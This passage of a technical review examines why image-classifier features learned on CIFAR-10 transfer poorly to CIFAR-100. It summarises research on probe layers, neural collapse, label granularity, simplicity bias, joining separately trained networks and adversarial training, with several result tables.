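To find out how general the effect is, Harun and colleagues trained 64 networks, fitted 8,604 probes and compared accuracy at the last layer before the output with accuracy at the best layer. Averaged over eight target datasets, the last layer retained 35.8% of the best layer's accuracy in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 73.4% in networks trained on CIFAR-100. For example, if a CIFAR-10 network's best layer scored 40% on a target dataset, a retention of 35.8% would mean a last-layer score of about 14%.

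The loss can't be this severe for every network and target. If Shafahi and colleagues' network had lost the same proportion of its accuracy, its best layer would have had to score more than 100% on CIFAR-100. In Harun and colleagues' experiments, every network trained on a CIFAR dataset had a tunnel, but 12 of the 64 networks had only a weak or negligible one. Of the eight widely used ImageNet models they tested, only the two ResNet-50s had clear tunnels, and these were weak. They conclude that the training data matter more than the network's excess size, which Masarczyk and colleagues had emphasised, and they warn against generalising from small datasets.

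The two groups also disagree about whether the later layers are useful. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. To measure how much information about the first five the network retained, they fitted a new classifier, which reached 74.4% accuracy on features taken before the tunnel but only 56.1% on features taken after the first task's tunnel. Harun and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a ResNet-18 and 100 ImageNet classes, and got the opposite result. Retraining on the first task recovered 51.4% accuracy with that task's later layers in place and 45.6% without them. This suggests the later layers had learned something specific to the task, at least when the task was more varied than five CIFAR-10 classes.

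Recent work on vision transformers suggests that the best layer to probe depends on how far the target data is from the training data. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) identifies this distance as the main reason deeper layers do worse. In a larger study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), an overlapping group fitted more than 144,000 probes to vision and language models, separately probing the output of each step within a transformer layer.

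For four large vision models, the usual last-layer probe scored between 82.8% and 92.0% on CIFAR-100. Probing at the best layer and step raised these scores by only 0.1 to 2.9 points. The possible gain was larger on datasets where the models did worse, such as simple line drawings, with a correlation of 0.87 between difficulty and gain across datasets. These gains are upper limits because the researchers picked the best location using test accuracy. The most successful location was a step whose output usually has more entries than the layer's final output, so its width may account for some of the gain.

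The choice of layer hardly affects the CIFAR-100 score of a modern model pretrained on a large, varied set of images, but it can decide the result for a small network trained only on CIFAR-10. Comparisons between two such small networks should report the scores at every layer, or use validation images to choose the layer for each network. Otherwise, a training method that only shortens the tunnel will appear to have made the network learn new features.

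### Similar classes

Overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 combines results on 55 animal and vehicle classes, many of which resemble something in CIFAR-10, with results on 45 classes that mostly do not. Suppose one network classifies 60% of the animals and vehicles correctly and 25% of everything else, while another scores 50% and 37%. Both have an overall accuracy of about 44%, but the second network's features are more useful for subjects outside CIFAR-10.

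Similarity between classes affects the result. When Masarczyk and colleagues probed CIFAR-10 networks on several other datasets, accuracy on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, declined least in the tunnel. The networks kept the information needed to recognize familiar classes, even though the photographs came from a different collection.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also come from the same collection and have the same resolution, so a network can reuse its edge and colour detectors without adjusting to a new kind of image. A good CIFAR-100 score is therefore weak evidence that the network would do well on medical scans or satellite photographs.

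Separate scores for the CIFAR-100 classes that resemble CIFAR-10 classes and those that don't would help to distinguish the explanations. If a new training method improves results for wolves and buses but not for bowls and oaks, it has probably improved features that were already useful for CIFAR-10. That would still be relevant to simplicity bias, because a network that recognises dogs by more than their simplest features should also be better at recognising wolves.

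### Architecture, augmentation and source accuracy

Ordinary training choices can change transfer by more than the differences researchers hope to detect. The table gives results from Harun and colleagues for networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes at CIFAR's resolution of 32 by 32 pixels. "Transfer" is the average last-layer accuracy on eight other datasets, including CIFAR-100. "Augmentation" means random crops and horizontal flips.

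| Network | Source accuracy, no augmentation (%) | Transfer, no augmentation (%) | Source accuracy, with augmentation (%) | Transfer, with augmentation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 11 layers | 52.2 | 36.7 | 63.7 | 44.1 |
| VGG, 11 layers, less early pooling | 63.1 | 40.9 | 70.3 | 50.2 |
| VGG, 17 layers | 52.0 | 22.4 | 65.8 | 36.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 34.4 | 16.9 | 49.7 | 34.9 |

Without augmentation, the standard 11-layer and 17-layer networks were almost equally accurate on the source dataset, but the shallower one transferred 14 points better. With augmentation, the deeper network was more accurate on the source and still transferred worse. Networks with the same source accuracy can therefore differ in other ways, and higher source accuracy doesn't guarantee better transfer. In Chou and colleagues' experiment, too, CIFAR-10 accuracy kept rising while CIFAR-100 accuracy fell.

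A network can still transfer poorly because it learned the source task poorly. This may partly explain the poor transfer of the ResNet-18 without augmentation, which did badly on both the source and the targets. Adversarial training usually lowers source accuracy, so if a robust network transfers worse, the cause may be the kind of features it learned or that it learned the source task less well. Comparing many networks over a range of source accuracies is more informative than comparing one pair.

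Crops and flips roughly doubled the ResNet-18's transfer accuracy. Across all the networks in the study, augmentation raised the last layer's accuracy from 64.3% to 78.4% of the best layer's. Adversarial training also shows the network altered versions of each image, so a fair comparison with standard training needs the same crops and flips in both runs. A control with random perturbations of the same size would also help separate the effect of the attack from that of extra variety.

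### Width and the fitting of the probe

A wider representation gives the probe more parameters. A CIFAR-100 probe has 51,300 parameters with a 512-entry representation and 204,900 with a ResNet-50's 2,048 entries. More entries also make it more likely that some combination of them happens to separate the classes, even if the network has learned nothing.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, demonstrate this in a simulation. They drew two hidden variables at random, passed them through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the results to a small network with random weights. They then fitted a linear probe to recover the two variables from the network's features. With about 100 features, the probe recovered them almost perfectly. With more features than that, its accuracy no longer showed whether the network was untrained or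 had been trained to recover the variables.

CIFAR-100 classes are much harder to recover than two smooth variables, so a few hundred random features are not enough to separate them. Even 4,096 random features achieved only 10.3% on ImageNet. But the simulation is still a strong reason to compare networks of equal width or to measure an untrained baseline for each width.

The result also depends on how the experimenter fits the probe. Masarczyk and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 for 30 passes, whereas Chou and colleagues started at a rate of 0.1 and allowed up to 50 passes. In their larger study, Odonnat and colleagues rescaled the features to have equal variance and then fitted a logistic regression. Because the problem is convex, these methods would approach the same minimum if they used the same objective and ran for long enough, but in practice experimenters stop earlier.

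The results of Lampinen and colleagues suggest that stopping training early favours features that take up much of the representation. If one network stores a harder feature weakly and another stores it strongly, a short training run may find it only in the second. Rescaling the features and tuning the learning rate separately for each network reduce this problem. An experimenter can also check whether a longer run changes the networks' ranking.

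### What a linear probe can miss

Kutluozen and colleagues also measure how much of the representation's variance the known variables explain, much as Lampinen and colleagues did, because a feature can get a high probe score while making up little of the representation. In the simulation with 1,024 features, the variables explained about 20% of the variance in the untrained network, 78% in a trained network, and 99% in a network trained with weight decay. A linear probe recovered the variables almost perfectly from all three.

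They also propose checking whether the strongest directions in the representation follow the known variables, and whether a probe fitted to images in one visual style still works in another. On these measures, six pretrained vision transformers had more structure than random features but much less than a representation dominated by those variables. However, a feature that explains little of the variance can still be enough for transfer if the new classifier learns to use it.

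Conversely, a low score can understate the information in $h$. If an entry of $h$ separates two classes only as a 3-slab does, with one class in the middle and the other on both sides, a linear probe can't use that entry to tell them apart, but a nonlinear probe could.

*Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) reports tests of classifiers with curved decision boundaries on features from several depths of a VGG-19 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Intermediate layers still tended to do better than the last one, particularly in the transformer. This suggests that the final layers lose information rather than just rearrange it. The evidence for CIFAR-100 is indirect, because the tests used CIFAR-10 labels.

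A sufficiently flexible probe could learn CIFAR-100 from the raw pixels, so its score would be weak evidence about the source network. A linear probe is useful because it can't do this, but it is a fairly arbitrary way to separate what a network has learned from what it hasn't.

Fine-tuning allows every weight in the network to change, while a linear probe trains only a linear classifier on fixed features. Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) compared 18 training methods on 19 tasks, including CIFAR-100, in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*. They found that linear probes gave poorer transfer than fine-tuning and led to different conclusions. A network whose features are nearly right for a task may do badly with a linear probe but well after a little fine-tuning.

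Fine-tuning on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, however, can hide differences between source networks, because a network trained from random weights can exceed 70% accuracy on the same data. Zhai and colleagues relied mainly on tests with 1,000 labelled images per task, which would be ten per class for CIFAR-100. With so few labels, the result depends more on what the network learned beforehand. If adversarial training improved both the few-label fine-tuning score and the linear probe score, the testing method would be a less likely explanation for the improvement.

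## Why do features learned on a few classes transfer badly?

Simplicity bias may explain why features learned on CIFAR-10 transfer poorly to CIFAR-100, but the labels may also be a cause, because training can weaken or discard any detail that isn't needed to tell the ten classes apart.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse, in which the representations of each class nearly coincide, sets in when training continues long after a network classifies every training image correctly. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described it in 2020. Researchers measure it by comparing the spread within classes with the distance between them:

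$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x)-\mu_y\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_i\,\|\mu_i-\mu\|^2},$$

where $\mu_y$ is the mean representation of the class that $x$ belongs to and $\mu$ is the average of all the class means. The ratio falls towards zero as the classes collapse.

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) give a small example of how collapse could hurt transfer. Suppose there are ten types of image, five of animals and five of objects, and a network learns only to tell animals from objects. If collapse were complete, the network would do this perfectly, but it would map every image to one of two points. A new classifier using its features to name the type could then not exceed 20% accuracy.

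Collapse is not this complete on new images. When Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ratio approached zero for the training images but levelled off well above zero for the test images. The same gap appeared with every dataset and architecture they tried. They therefore tested whether partial collapse also harms transfer, using two networks that first learned a two-class task:

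- A fully connected network learned to tell odd from even digits using 1,000 MNIST images. The researchers then fine-tuned it to recognise all ten digits using 500 others.
- A ResNet-18 learned to tell objects (airplane, automobile, ship and truck) from animals (bird, cat, frog and horse) using 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. The researchers then fine-tuned it to recognise the eight original classes using 10,000 others.

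Copies of each network were saved during the first stage of training, and every copy was then fine-tuned. The more a copy's representations of its training images had collapsed, the lower its accuracy after fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning gave it a chance to relearn the missing detail. But collapse increases with training time, so anything else that changes late in training could also explain the result.

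In a small MNIST network, the last layer collapsed sooner and more than the layers before it. This may be one reason earlier layers often transfer better. It can't be the only one, because the fall in rank that Masarczyk and colleagues saw in a VGG-19 came long before neural collapse normally sets in.

### Collapse with many source classes

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse can help transfer. They measure it for a pair of classes by

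$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_1 + \mathrm{Var}_2}{2\,\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}.$$

If each class has a variance of 1 and the means are 5 apart, $V$ is 0.04. When $V$ is small for two classes the network has never seen, a few labelled images are enough to tell them apart, because every image lies close to its class mean.

The theory treats whole classes as data points. A classifier fitted to randomly chosen images usually works on other images from the same source. Similarly, a network that forms tight clusters for many randomly chosen classes should form them for other classes from the same collection. The bound on the difference in clustering between the source classes and new ones shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{l}$, where $l$ is the number of source classes, provided that the network keeps the class means apart.

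Galanti and colleagues trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes, then tested them on tasks with five new classes and a few labelled images of each. With more source classes, the source images tended to cluster less tightly, but images of the new classes clustered more tightly and accuracy on them rose. So when there are few source classes, tight clustering of their images is a poor sign of good transfer. Adding classes presumably also added training images, which may account for some of the improvement.

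The assumption that source and target classes come from the same collection also matters. The benchmarks CIFAR-FS and FC-100 both divide CIFAR-100's classes into source and target sets. CIFAR-FS divides them at random, while FC-100 keeps each superclass together, so its target classes have no closely related classes in the source. With five labelled images per class, the researchers' best version scored 82.9% on CIFAR-FS and 56.9% on FC-100. Part of the difference arises because FC-100's target classes resemble one another more and are harder to tell apart. The theory fits transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 poorly because the source has only ten classes and many target classes are unlike any of them.

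### Detail that survives collapse

A network trained on few labels can still retain a good deal of detail. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it showed neural collapse, then tried to recover the original ten classes in three steps.

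1. They reduced the representations to two dimensions and split each merged class into two clusters, without using the original labels.
2. They trained a linear classifier on the full representations to predict the ten clusters.
3. They matched clusters to classes in whichever way gave the highest accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images.

The classifier was more than 93% accurate, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The two original classes remained distinct within each merged class even after 1,000 passes through the data. The researchers also proved that two clusters with the same label can remain separate, for a network with one hidden layer and four clusters of random data.

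This is possible because the collapse ratio measures the size of the differences within a class, and a small difference can still be reliable. Suppose two class means are 10 apart, and each class has two subclasses whose means differ by 0.1. If images vary by only about 0.01 around their subclass mean, the ratio is about 0.0001, which looks like complete collapse. Yet a linear classifier can separate the subclasses almost without error. It needs weights about 100 times larger than it would to separate the classes, and a short training run or a penalty on large weights may keep them from growing that large.

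The choice of pairs also matters. To put airplanes and dogs in one class and automobiles and frogs in another, a network has to tell airplanes from automobiles and dogs from frogs. It gains little from learning features that airplanes and dogs share. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu repeated the experiment with CIFAR-100's official superclasses, whose members resemble each other. Bicycles and motorcycles became mixed together, though both stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also became mixed. When the researchers merged the CIFAR-100 classes at random, the original classes separated much better.

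This helps reconcile the three studies. Hui and colleagues found that collapse hurt when they used natural groups, animals and objects, for which a network can rely on shared properties. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu mostly used unnatural groups, so the network needed detail about each member. Galanti and colleagues showed that more source classes make a representation more useful for new classes. In each case, the representation kept the distinctions that the labels required, while others weakened or never formed. Architecture also matters, since the hidden detail appeared in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG networks.

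### Coarse and fine labels

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) explains how labels can determine which features a network learns. It considers two broad classes, such as cats and dogs, each made up of $k$ subclasses, such as breeds. An image is a set of patches. Some patches contain a feature common to the whole class, such as the shape of a dog's ears, others contain a feature specific to the breed, and the rest are noise. A "hard" image, such as a close-up of fur, lacks the common feature, so only the breed feature can identify the animal.

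The network has one hidden layer of pattern detectors. At the start of training, it responds about equally to common and breed features. With only the labels "cat" and "dog", training then proceeds as follows:

1. Every dog image contains the common dog feature, but only about one in $k$ contains the feature of a given breed.
2. The detectors for the common feature therefore receive about $k$ times as much of a push from the gradient and grow about $k$ times faster.
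3. Once the common feature classifies the training images confidently, the loss is close to zero and learning nearly stops.
4. The response to each breed feature is then about $k$ times weaker than the response to the common one.

If there were 50 breeds and the response to the common feature reached 5, the response to a breed feature would be about 0.1. Noise can easily overwhelm a signal this weak, so the network often misclassifies hard images. With breed labels, the common and breed features appear equally often within each class, so their detectors grow at the same rate and the network classifies both easy and hard images well.

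In this theorem, a single linear filter can detect either a breed feature or a common one, and both are equally strong where they occur, so breed features are no more complex. The network neglects them because they are rare within the classes that the labels define, which makes the neglect an effect of the labels rather than simplicity bias.

Hong and colleagues tested the idea on iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs of living things. They pretrained a ResNet-34 with labels from different levels of the biological hierarchy, then fine-tuned it to distinguish 11 broad groups. Finer labels reduced the error up to about 1,000 labels, but the error rose again when the labels became too fine. With one label per image, a network can only learn incidental details. Random subclass labels did worst of all, so adding labels helps only if they follow real differences that matter for the target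 task.

The theorem exaggerates the effect by assuming that the training data contain no hard images. Both the theorem and the experiments also go from fine labels to coarse ones on the same kinds of images, whereas a CIFAR-10 network transferred to CIFAR-100 must recognise new classes. The mechanism still suggests why a single "dog" label puts little pressure on a network to learn details that would later help it tell a wolf from a fox.

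### Features from the middle of training

If training first builds up useful features and later makes them relatively weaker, the best time to take a representation may be before training ends. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov give theoretical support for this in networks with small initial weights. Early in training, each neuron turns towards one of a few directions determined by the data, and the neurons that align with these directions soon grow much larger than the rest. For data arranged in an XOR pattern, Tsoy and Konstantinov show that the other neurons' share of the total weight eventually approaches zero. This result relies on an assumption about how a four-neuron network converges, which they checked by simulation.

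They also tested a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR in which both the digit and the photograph predicted every label. They trained a ResNet-18 for 256 passes through the data and periodically fitted a linear classifier to its last-layer representation. The classifier had to identify the photographs in images where the digit no longer matched the photograph.

The classifier's accuracy rose quickly and peaked at about 45%. The same training procedure gave about 90% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. With a small penalty on large weights, the classifier's accuracy fell by 8.1 points between passes 64 and 256. Without the penalty, its accuracy did not fall, but its weights became about 50 times larger than those of the penalized classifier. The network had evidently kept the information about the photographs, but at such a small scale that it was hard to use, much like the small differences that survive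 neural collapse.

The low peak is good evidence of simplicity bias, because training on these labels strongly favored learning the photographs. The later fall is harder to interpret, because simplicity bias and neural collapse would both make the photographs' features relatively smaller late in training, and the experiment does not separate the two. Tsoy and Konstantinov point out that simplicity bias begins early in training and neural collapse comes at the end, and they suspect that the two have different causes.

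They suggest stopping early or training in a lazier regime so that the network keeps more of its initial random features, but either could reduce accuracy on the source task. They also suggest adding normalisation layers to counter the disproportionate size of the simple features.

### The pretraining bottleneck

Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) argue in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* that networks lose useful features even when the pretraining data include the target task. They attribute this to a bias towards sparse representations, which stochastic gradient descent, weight decay and early stopping all encourage. A feature survives training if adding it to those the network already has reduces the error. If two features provide the same information about the source labels, the network tends to keep whichever it finds first, even though a later task may need the other.

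They illustrate this with two features, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, and four populations of data. Each population contains three of the four points in the table. The last column shows a mixture that draws 40%, 10%, 30% and 20% of its examples from populations 1 to 4 respectively, proportions chosen here for illustration.

| $(\varphi_1, \varphi_2)$ | Label | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 | Population 4 | Mixture |
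|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | + | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 32.5% |
| (−1, 0) | + | 0% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 17.5% |
| (0, 1) | − | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% | 27.5% |
| (0, −1) | − | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 22.5% |

No straight line separates the two labels in the mixture. The best one misclassifies the rarest point, (−1, 0), and classifies the other 82.5% of the examples correctly. The rule "positive if $\varphi_1$ exceeds 0.5" achieves this accuracy without using $\varphi_2$, and no linear classifier that uses both features is more accurate. A network with a sparsity bias therefore keeps only $\varphi_1$.

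Suppose someone reuses this network on population 3, where $\varphi_2$ alone would classify every example correctly. But the frozen network provides only $\varphi_1$, which is 0 for negative examples and −1 or 1 for positive ones. A linear classifier can reach only 75% accuracy on this 3-slab. Population 3 made up 30% of the pretraining data, and more data of the same kind would not have helped.

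The two features are equally simple in this example, and which one the network learns depends on which point is rarest. The example also relies on linear boundaries, since a network that could compute $|\varphi_1|$ would classify all four points correctly. Yang, Zhang and Bottou defend this restriction by arguing that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that it amounts to fitting a linear classifier on a larger set of fixed features. They also assume the network still makes errors on its training data, because they think a network that fitted the whole mixture perfectly would have learned every feature. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 usually fit their training data, so the example does not describe them directly.

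Much of their evidence comes from earlier work. They cite the gaps that remained after Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of networks trained on digits paired with clothing or vehicles. They also point to a benchmark of genomic tasks where models trained from scratch averaged 0.761 and the best of eight pretrained models averaged 0.725. That difference could also reflect how well each architecture suited the tasks.

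Their own experiment compares one long training run with several short ones. They trained a single ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 450,000 steps. They also divided 400,000 steps among two, four or five ResNet-50s with different random seeds and concatenated their representations. The table shows linear-probe accuracy in percent.

| Networks joined | Steps for each | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
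|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450,000 | 78.4 | 33.7 | 71.0 | 90.4 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 78.5 | 40.4 | 74.2 | 91.2 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 78.3 | 42.9 | 76.8 | 92.7 |
| 5 | 80,000 | 77.8 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 92.8 |

Joining five networks slightly reduced accuracy on ImageNet but raised it by 6.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 12.5 points on iNaturalist. The short runs had apparently learned different features that were interchangeable on ImageNet but not on the other two datasets.

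Two other differences could have contributed to the gain. Five joined ResNet-50s give a probe 10,240 numbers, five times as many as a single network does. Each of the five also trained for less than a fifth as long as the single network, and features from earlier in training may transfer better. The comparison doesn't include a single network stopped at 80,000 steps or one with an equally wide representation.

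### Joining separately trained networks

Zhang and Bottou (2023) addressed the first of these problems in earlier experiments, reported in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*. They trained four ResNet-50s separately on ImageNet, each for the full 90 passes, and joined their representations. They compared the result with a single wider network that had the same number of parameters and, as a stricter control, with the same four-part network trained all at once.

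| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.58 | 37.91 | 73.23 | 90.57 |
| One wider ResNet-50 | 93.9 | 77.58 | 37.34 | 72.65 | 90.86 |
| Four parts trained together | 94 | 75.62 | 41.89 | 74.06 | 90.61 |
| Four networks trained separately | 94 | 78.15 | 46.55 | 78.19 | 93.09 |

The separately trained networks were only 0.6 points better than the wider network on ImageNet, but 5.5 points better on CIFAR-100 and 9.2 on iNaturalist. They were also 4.1 points better on CIFAR-100 than the four parts trained together. Both of those representations had the same width and architecture, so width can't explain the whole gain. Even a network with 375 million parameters reached only 74.81% on CIFAR-100.

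When the four parts trained together, one accounted for nearly all the accuracy. A linear classifier reached 74.3% on ImageNet using that part alone, but only 9.3%, 1.0% and 0.4% using each of the others. Once one part had reduced the loss, the others had little left to learn from. Training the networks separately prevents this because each has to solve the whole task.

Zhang and Bottou also explain why this redundancy goes unnoticed on the source dataset. Giving a linear classifier more features can't raise the lowest loss it can reach. If two representations both allow the lowest loss possible on ImageNet, joining them can't lower it further, so neither adds anything to the other there. On another dataset, however, each may contain information that the other lacks.

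A single training run may find many of these features at different times but fail to keep them all. In tests on new classes with few labelled images, the researchers combined five snapshots of a ResNet-18 from one run with a high learning rate. The combination did about as well as five separately trained networks and much better than the best single snapshot.

Fine-tuning reduces the joined networks' advantage over the wider network. When Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned the four joined networks as one, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 86.5%, slightly below the wider network's 87.1%. Fine-tuning the four separately and then joining them raised it to 88.0%. That is less than a point above the wider network, compared with a gain of 5.5 points for linear probes, so a network could learn most of the missing features from the CIFAR-100 training images.

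### How much is due to the labels?

In another experiment, Zhang and Bottou changed the training but not the labels. They trained ResNet-18s on each CIFAR dataset, with and without a small weight decay, and then fitted a linear probe on the networks' features to classify the other dataset.

| Test | No weight decay (%) | Weight decay (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on CIFAR-10 | 91.41 | 94.89 |
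| Trained on CIFAR-10, probed on CIFAR-100 | 49.68 | 29.17 |
| Trained and tested on CIFAR-100 | 70.37 | 76.78 |
| Trained on CIFAR-100, probed on CIFAR-10 | 78.87 | 75.92 |

Weight decay made both networks more accurate on the dataset they were trained on, but it lowered transfer accuracy by 20.5 points for the CIFAR-10 network and by only 3.0 for the CIFAR-100 network. A network that has to tell 100 classes apart presumably needs most of its features, so weight decay removes fewer useful ones. CIFAR-10 is also an easier target, which may hide some of the damage to the CIFAR-100 network's features.

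The CIFAR-10 network trained with weight decay scored 47.6 points lower on CIFAR-100 than a network trained on CIFAR-100. Training on the same CIFAR-10 images and labels without weight decay recovered 20.5 of those points. This suggests that at most the other 27.1 points are unavoidable when learning from CIFAR-10. The comparison has no untrained network as a baseline, so some of the recovered accuracy may come from random features that weight decay would have erased.

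The gains from joining networks can also be explained without simplicity bias. A feature that one ResNet-50 lacks can't be very hard to learn if another learns it from the same training with a different random seed. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that ensembles helped when all the features were equally complex but not when a simpler one was available. Joining networks should therefore recover features that a single run misses by chance, but not features that every run misses because they are hard to learn.

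Tsoy and Konstantinov's MNIST-CIFAR experiment isolates simplicity bias much better. The photographs predicted every label, and networks could learn them without the digits, so neither the labels nor the difficulty of the task explains why a linear classifier could identify only 45% of them. None of the experiments on ordinary photographs includes a comparable measurement, so simplicity bias could account for much of the gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 features or very little of it.

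## How does adversarial training change the features a network learns?

Adversarial training changes which features lower the loss within a single training run, whereas joining separately trained networks collects features that single runs happen to miss. The effect of adversarial training depends on which features the network would otherwise have used, which may include patterns too faint for people to notice.

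### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many faint patterns in images predict the labels. Ordinary training rewards any feature that helps predict the label, so networks learn these patterns too, and an attack can fool a network by altering them.

Their definitions are for two classes, with labels $y$ of 1 and −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

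$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in a permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the correct label on unmodified images but not under attack. For a linear feature with weights $w$, an $\ell_2$ attack with budget $\epsilon$ lowers $y f(x)$ by exactly $\epsilon\|w\|$. In an invented example with a budget of 0.5, an outline with a usefulness of 0.5 and weights of length 0.4 keeps a correlation of 0.3 under attack, so it is robust. A faint texture with a usefulness of 0.8 and weights of length 2 drops to −0.2, so it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training favours the texture because it predicts better. Faint patterns tend to be fragile because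 they vary little between images. Scaling them to a variance of 1 takes large weights, which also magnify the perturbation.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only non-robust features should be useful, to test whether those features are enough to classify ordinary photographs.

1. They trained a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. They gave each training image a target class. In one dataset the target was random. In the other it was always the next class in the list, so every airplane became an "automobile".
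3. They perturbed each image, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, to make the network assign it to the target class. Spread evenly, this budget changes each pixel value by about 2/255.
4. They labelled the perturbed images with their target classes, trained a new network on them, and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

Nearly all the training labels look wrong to a person, yet the new network was 63.3% accurate with random targets and 43.7% with fixed targets. Guessing would score 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%.

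In the fixed-target dataset, the visible content also predicts every training label, but by a rule that is wrong at test time. A network that used this rule would label a test airplane as an automobile. The new network made this kind of error on only 16.2% of the test images, so it relied more on the faint perturbations than on the visible objects.

Ilyas and colleagues also built datasets that should contain only the features a chosen network uses. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the chosen network gave it nearly the same representation as the training image. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label, then trained new networks on these datasets in the ordinary way. The table shows percent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set.

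| Training method and images | No attack | $\ell_2$ attack, budget 0.25 | $\ell_2$ attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Standard, images rebuilt from a standard network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Standard, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |

Ordinary training on images generated from a robust network's representation produced a fairly robust network. That representation must therefore leave out many of the fragile features that a standard network uses.

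Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit a blind spot in one network's weights without adding or removing a predictive feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, but claim that useful non-robust features are enough to make networks vulnerable.

### Robust feature leakage

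The random-target result could also arise because an attack can shift a robust feature slightly even if it can't reverse it. In their reply to this objection, Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attack can move by 0.1. Under random labels, the feature averages zero for both classes before the attack. Afterwards, it averages 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for those labelled "dog". A network could learn from this weak correlation and then classify ordinary images easily, since the feature is ten times stronger in them.

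Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this could matter. Goh took ten linear features from a robust linear classifier, for which robustness can be proved, and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. Its accuracy on the ordinary test set was 23.5% after training on the random-target images and 6.81%, which is below chance, after training on the fixed-target images. The below-chance result matches the example, in which a cat relabelled as a dog still has a feature value of 0.9, so the classifier learns the wrong rule from the robust feature.

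The 63.3% figure therefore can't be credited to non-robust features alone. The leakage could be larger than Goh measured, since a deep network can use robust features that a linear one can't. The 43.7% figure is much better evidence because leakage would have to overcome robust features that point to the wrong class.

A feature that predicts CIFAR-10 labels may be of little use for anything else. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard, under which non-robust features should support good representations by themselves if they are as useful as natural image features. Losing features that fail this standard could lower accuracy on the source dataset with little loss on a new one.

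### What adversarial training removes

If standard networks depend on non-robust features, the direct effect of adversarial training is to take features away. Ilyas and colleagues work this out for a linear classifier that separates two normally distributed classes. Robust training learns the correct class means but overestimates the variance in each direction. If the true variance is $\sigma$, the learned variance is

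$$\sigma_r = \frac{\sigma}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^2}{4}},$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the budget. The classifier's weight in each direction is the class mean divided by this variance. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$, a direction with a true variance of 1 loses about 16% of its weight. A direction with a true variance of 0.01, where a small perturbation counts for much more, loses about 93%. The robust classifier has the same directions to choose from as the standard one, and it now makes little use of some of them.

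Another experiment on CIFAR-10 supports the same conclusion. When Ilyas and colleagues made the fixed-target images with a robust network instead of a standard one, the new network trained on them got only 5.8% of test images right and followed the visible content on 65.5%. The perturbations evidently contained few predictive features. The test's design partly explains this, since small perturbations usually don't change a robust network's prediction.

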